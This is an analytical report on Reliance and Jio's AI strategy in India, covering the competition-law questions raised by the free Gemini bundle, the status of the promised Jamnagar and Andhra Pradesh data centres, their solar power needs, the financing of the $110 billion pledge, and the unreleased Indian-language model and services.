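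The price of Google's cheaper plan, AI Plus, is a more realistic measure of the gift's value. It costs 399 rupees a month, or 199 for the first six months, according to Google's *Do more with AI for less*, which comes to 5,982 rupees over 18 months, about a sixth of Reliance's figure. AI Plus has less storage and lower limits, but its normal price matches that of ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's budget plan, as TechRepublic's *Google Challenges ChatGPT With $2.50 AI Plan in India* noted. Even this lower value works out at 332 rupees a month, about 50% more than the average Jio customer pays for phone service, and few start-ups could match a gift of that size.

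### Whether the offer breaks competition law

Even if the CCI found Jio dominant in telecom, a predatory pricing case would be difficult because the product given away is an AI assistant, and Jio is not dominant in assistants. The CCI would also need to compare the price with the cost, normally the extra cost of serving each user, but neither Jio nor Google has published who pays for the computing. If Google does, Jio may not be selling below its own cost. The case might then be stronger against Google, which the CCI found in 2022 to have abused its dominance in the market for Android phones.

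A complainant would do better to argue that Jio is using its strength in one market to enter or protect another. Indian law separately prohibits dominant companies from doing this. The complainant would still have to show foreclosure, that the offer shuts competitors out of customers they need. That is difficult while a Jio customer can install ChatGPT in a minute and use it over the same connection. India's net neutrality rules also bar Jio from charging more for data used by a rival assistant or slowing it down. A contract forbidding Jio to promote other assistants would strengthen the case, but there is no public evidence of one.

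Defenders of the offer can also point out that competitors made similar ones. Airtel began giving its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, in July 2025. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year to people in India who signed up from 4 November 2025, five days after the Jio offer began. Indians could choose among several good assistants without paying, which is a large and immediate benefit for a student who could not afford 1,950 rupees a month.

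But the competing giveaways don't help an Indian company such as Sarvam, which eventually has to charge for its work. OpenAI can survive a year without Indian subscription revenue much more easily than Sarvam can. The offers could therefore leave India with several competing American assistants and few Indian ones, which would be at odds with Reliance's promise of AI sovereignty. Competition law is badly suited to this problem because the CCI looks for a single dominant company or group, and several rich companies giving away similar products do not count as one.

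Reliance's record with apps is another reason to doubt the critics' mechanism. The Economist observed that the group has built shops far more successfully than shopping apps, and that its streaming service owes its scale to a merger with Disney's Hotstar. All these businesses had access to Jio's customers, who evidently did not use an app just because Reliance offered it. They may treat its AI services the same way.

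The CCI published a market study on AI in early October 2025. It warned that the cost of computing and the difficulty of getting data could keep new companies out, and it encouraged businesses to audit their own AI systems for competition problems. The study made no finding against Reliance, and it could not have assessed Reliance and Google's bundled offer, which the companies announced about three weeks later.

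No CCI case against the bundle appears to be public. Jio's draft prospectus reports 26 statutory or regulatory actions against the company's subsidiaries, but its summary does not separate out competition matters, so it does not show whether any of the 26 is such a case.

Reliance does not seem to have directly answered the charge of monopoly in AI either. Ambani's promise of cheap intelligence and his son's case for partnerships come closest, but they leave unclear what would stop Reliance from raising prices or favouring its own services once customers depended on them. The first free Gemini subscriptions run out at the end of April 2027. Google and Jio will then have to decide what to charge, and customers will find out how easily they can switch.

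## Whether the data centres and AI services will arrive as promised

Reliance can come to dominate India's AI computing only if it builds what it has announced. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that the first 120 MW at Jamnagar is running. Those 120 MW are 4 per cent of the 3 GW that press reports gave for the site in January 2025, though Reliance does not appear to have promised 3 GW by any date.

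### What Reliance promised, and when

| Date | Claim | Who made it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Up to 2 GW of computing for AI | Mukesh Ambani | None | No site confirmed open |
| September 2023 | A model trained on Indian languages | Reliance and Nvidia | None | No known release |
| October 2024 | 1 GW at Jamnagar, expandable | Mukesh Ambani | None | No site confirmed open |
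| 2 January 2025 | AI infrastructure at Jamnagar, no size given | Akash Ambani | 24 months | Due in four weeks |
| Later in January 2025 | 3 GW at Jamnagar | Press reports | None from Reliance | Not a company target |
| November 2025 | 1 GW in Andhra Pradesh | State government and a Reliance joint venture | 2030 (joint venture) | Not yet due |
| February and June 2026 | First 120 MW at Jamnagar | Mukesh and Akash Ambani | End of 2026 | Unconfirmed |
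| June 2026 | 168 MW at Jamnagar for Meta | Reliance and Meta | June 2028 | Not yet due |

Ambani told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Reliance was building for 1 GW, "expandable to multiple gigawatts at one location", according to Entrepreneur India's *Reliance to Build World’s Largest Data Centre in Jamnagar*. His son Akash gave the two-year deadline at an event for the 25th anniversary of the Jamnagar refinery. The Tribune's *Reliance to develop AI infrastructure in Jamnagar in record 24 months* reported that Akash had committed to develop "AI infrastructure" there, which could mean a site of almost any size.

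Press reports of a 3 GW centre followed later that month. Maginative's *Reliance to Build Massive 3GW Data Center in India* put the cost at $20–30 billion and noted that India's total capacity was then under 1 GW. It also quoted Akash's 24-month target, so a reader could easily conclude that Reliance had promised all 3 GW by January 2027. By October 2025 the usual description was vaguer. Outlook Money wrote of a "gigawatt-scale" centre, which could describe a site that might one day reach 1 GW.

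The Andhra Pradesh plan is less clear. In November 2025 the state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, announced that Reliance would build a 1 GW AI data centre there. Later that month Digital Connexion, which Reliance owns jointly with the investment firm Brookfield and the data centre company Digital Realty, said it would invest $11 billion by 2030 in 1 GW of data centre capacity at Visakhapatnam, a city in the state. These may be one project or two. Akash Ambani did not mention Andhra Pradesh when he described Reliance's AI plans to shareholders in June 2026.

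### The first 120 MW

Reliance has not moved its end-of-2026 deadline for the first phase. To meet it, the company must connect the power and cooling, install and test the chips, and then give customers access. Reliance had begun work on the chips by June, when Akash said it was "operationalising an initial fleet" of Nvidia GB300s. By his figures, that fleet has more than a third of the computing speed planned for the full 120 MW, so it would need roughly 45 MW if power use rises in proportion. He did not say where the chips were or who was using them.

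Reliance reported its quarterly results on 30 October, two days after Jio's listing. No public report from then or since appears to confirm that the 120 MW has power, has its chips or is serving customers. The deadline has not passed, and Reliance may be saving the news for a ceremony, so the lack of confirmation does not prove that the project is late.

If the site opens on time, Akash will have kept his 24-month promise as he worded it, but the site will have only 12 per cent of the gigawatt his father described in 2024. Meta's centre brings the capacity at Jamnagar with a stated size and date to 288 MW by mid-2028. Meta's lease is better evidence than another speech because it gives Reliance a paying tenant and a deadline that an outside company will want it to meet. The joint statement in The Pioneer also mentions "an option to scale", but does not specify by how much.

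### Reliance's building record

Ambani told shareholders in June that Reliance Intelligence was entering a new phase, "Execution". Reliance has long regarded execution as its strength, and claimed "impeccable execution capabilities" in its *RIL 46 AGM Transcripts* (2023). Its best example is the refinery at Jamnagar itself, which it commissioned in 2000 in a record 36 months, according to *An extraordinary vision*, a company history. Jio is the other example. The Economist estimated that Reliance had put more than $50 billion into telecom infrastructure since Jio's launch in 2016.

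Jio was also slow to launch. Reliance acquired 4G spectrum in 2010 but did not begin commercial service until 2016. The clean-energy business, which is supposed to power the data centres, has also taken longer than planned. In 2021 Ambani announced a three-year plan to invest in new factories, including one for batteries. By June 2026 the solar factory was working, but the battery factory was still due to open "this year". His son Anant, who runs the business, admitted that building it had been "harder and more complex than any roadmap could fully anticipate", according to Reliance Industries.

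This record gives critics better reason to doubt Reliance's dates than its ability to build on a large scale. But a delay of two or three years would matter a great deal to an Indian start-up that needs chips now.

### The electricity

A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Solar panels average much less than their rated capacity because of night and cloud. Adani Green Energy, which has a very large solar park in Kutch, has reported that its solar plants average about 25 per cent of capacity. At that rate, 1 GW of constant demand needs about 4 GW of solar capacity.

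The centre also needs batteries. If the panels can run it directly for nine hours a day, the batteries must supply 1 GW for the other 15, or 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Batteries lose perhaps an eighth of the energy that passes through them, which raises the solar requirement to about 4.4 GW. A run of cloudy monsoon days would require more panels and batteries, or power from the grid.

Reliance's plans are large enough to equip a 1 GW data centre with solar panels and batteries. At its peak rate, the company aims to install 55 MW of panels and 150 MWh of batteries a day in Kutch, which would cover the centre's panels in about 80 days and its batteries in about 100. The first phase of its battery factory is meant to make 40 GWh a year, more than twice what the centre would need. But these are targets, and by June Reliance had made only about 1 GW of its new solar modules.

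The finished Kutch site should generate over 40 TWh a year. A 3 GW data centre running at full power would use about 26 TWh, or two-thirds of it. Reliance also plans to use the electricity for other purposes, including green hydrogen. It aims to produce 3 million tonnes a year, or the equivalent in chemicals, within ten years. That would take around 150 TWh a year, at a typical 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. Reliance would have to build far more solar capacity than it plans in Kutch, or choose between producing hydrogen and powering the data centre.

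Ambani's offer of up to 10 GW of surplus green power needs the same adjustment. If he meant the rated capacity of solar panels, the surplus could run about 2.5 GW of data centres around the clock, before battery losses. The first 120 MW would use almost 5 per cent of that, compared with about 1 per cent if the full 10 GW were available continuously.

For the first phase, the transmission line is a more immediate problem than the number of solar panels. Akash promised that the Jamnagar site would run entirely on solar power from Kutch, but the line connecting them was still under construction in June. If it is late, Reliance could still open the data centre on time with electricity from the grid or its refinery complex, but it would be breaking its clean energy promise, at least temporarily.

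### The money

Ambani pledged $110 billion over seven years, an average of $15.7 billion a year. Morgan Stanley had earlier estimated Reliance's spending on AI data centres at $12–15 billion, slightly less than a single year's share of the pledge.

Ambani wrote in Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement* that Reliance pays for its ambitions "through strong internal accruals", meaning profits it keeps in the business. In the year to March 2026 the group earned $21.9 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and spent $15.2 billion on capital projects, leaving $6.7 billion to cover interest, tax and dividends. If the AI money came on top of existing investment, total capital spending would be about $31 billion a year, far more than the group earned, and Reliance would have to cut other projects, borrow heavily or bring in partners. If the pledge includes energy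 and telecom spending that Reliance would have done anyway, it is much more affordable but less impressive.

The sale of Jio shares in October 2026 does little to fill the gap directly. Investors bid for more than 22 times the shares on offer, according to Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026), but Jio had earmarked about 91 per cent of the proceeds for repaying debt. In May The Economist expected the sale to raise around $3.5 billion, which would leave about $0.3 billion for everything else, or roughly one week of spending under the AI pledge. However, repaying debt makes it easier for Jio to borrow again, and its listed shares give it another way to raise money later.

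High fuel prices have so far helped Reliance's refining business, which supplies much of its cash. Khan (2026) reported in *RIL posts record Q2 revenue on strong Jio, O2C show* that earnings before interest, tax and depreciation from oil and chemicals rose by 68 per cent year on year in July to September. The Economist had warned that high crude prices, caused by the war in Iran, would hurt refining, but fuel prices rose even faster than crude. Reliance can therefore probably afford its first AI sites, though refining margins this high are unlikely to last for seven years.

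The capacity the pledge would buy depends on who pays for the chips. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a fully equipped gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that price, the first 120 MW would cost $6–7 billion and the whole pledge would buy about 2 GW, with nothing left for solar panels. The press estimate of $20–30 billion for 3 GW could cover little more than buildings and electrical equipment.

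Reliance can build more if its tenants bring their own computers, as Google is due to at its Jamnagar cloud region. The site could then reach a gigawatt without Reliance owning most of the computers there. That would be a sensible property and power business, but it would add less to the "sovereign" capacity that Ambani promised.

Owning the chips is riskier. Investors have so far tolerated Reliance's low return on capital, and one fund manager told The Economist that most would rather Ambani reinvest the cash than return it. They could wait for returns from Jio because fibre and towers last for decades. AI chips may be out of date in five years, so Reliance would have much less time to find paying customers and earn its money back.

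### The language model and the missing software

More than three years ago, Reliance and Nvidia announced an Indian-language model, one of Reliance's oldest AI promises, but there is no sign that they have released it. In February 2024 a group of Indian engineering schools backed by Reliance presented a model called Hanooman, but the start-up SML launched it, and it has not become the basis of Jio's services.

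In June 2026 Reliance was still describing most of its AI products as future plans. It promised services in 22 Indian languages, including a general assistant, a tool for small shopkeepers, and others for health, education and farming. Ambani's speech, in FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026), gives no launch dates for these five. He also promised "AI to everyone, everywhere", almost repeating his words at the August 2023 shareholder meeting.

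Jio did set a deadline for one product, a call agent it said it would launch "later this year". The agent would join a phone call when a customer says "Hey Jio", transcribe it in the speakers' own languages, and be able to book a taxi or order food. If it works well, it would be a real advance for people who find apps difficult, and Jio could offer it to over 500 million customers with nothing to install.

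The agent might also ease a shortage of data. English dominates the web text that companies use to train their models. Hindi has several hundred million speakers but makes up only a fraction of one per cent of some of the largest collections, and many of India's other languages have far less. Jio carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day, but it cannot simply record them. A customer who invites the agent into a call would let Jio process the conversation, though Jio has not made clear whether it could train models on the recording or whether everyone on the call would have to agree.

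Ambani said that global companies, unlike Jio, "build in English and translate later". This describes current models poorly, since they learn from many languages at once and can answer directly in Hindi or Tamil. Reliance itself seems to find them good enough. Its streaming service JioHotstar uses ChatGPT to help viewers find programmes, and the feature recognises Indian accents and regional languages, according to FinTech BizNews. Reliance may still do better in the smaller languages, where foreign companies have less reason to invest, but it has not yet shown that it can.

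The Economist doubted that Reliance could become more than an infrastructure provider. A venture capitalist in Bangalore told the magazine that the company would struggle to attract top developers. The Economist added that a hierarchy suited to refineries and shops may not suit work that depends on scarce talent and a tolerance for failure. This is informed opinion, but Reliance's weak record with shopping apps and the missing language model support it.

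Reliance replies that it is hiring AI researchers, investing in start-ups and working with Indian universities. Ambani also pointed out that Jio had risen from 340th to 20th in a World Intellectual Property Organization ranking of what he called "the velocity of innovation through patents". Patents show that Jio's engineers are inventing things, perhaps mostly for its network, but are weak evidence that the company can make an AI assistant people prefer to Gemini or ChatGPT.

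The Economist's last concern was management. Insiders told it that big decisions still pass through Ambani, who also has the political connections, and it is unclear whether his children share his skill at making large bets. The AI pledge runs until early 2033, when he will be 75, so his son Akash may well have to fulfil it.
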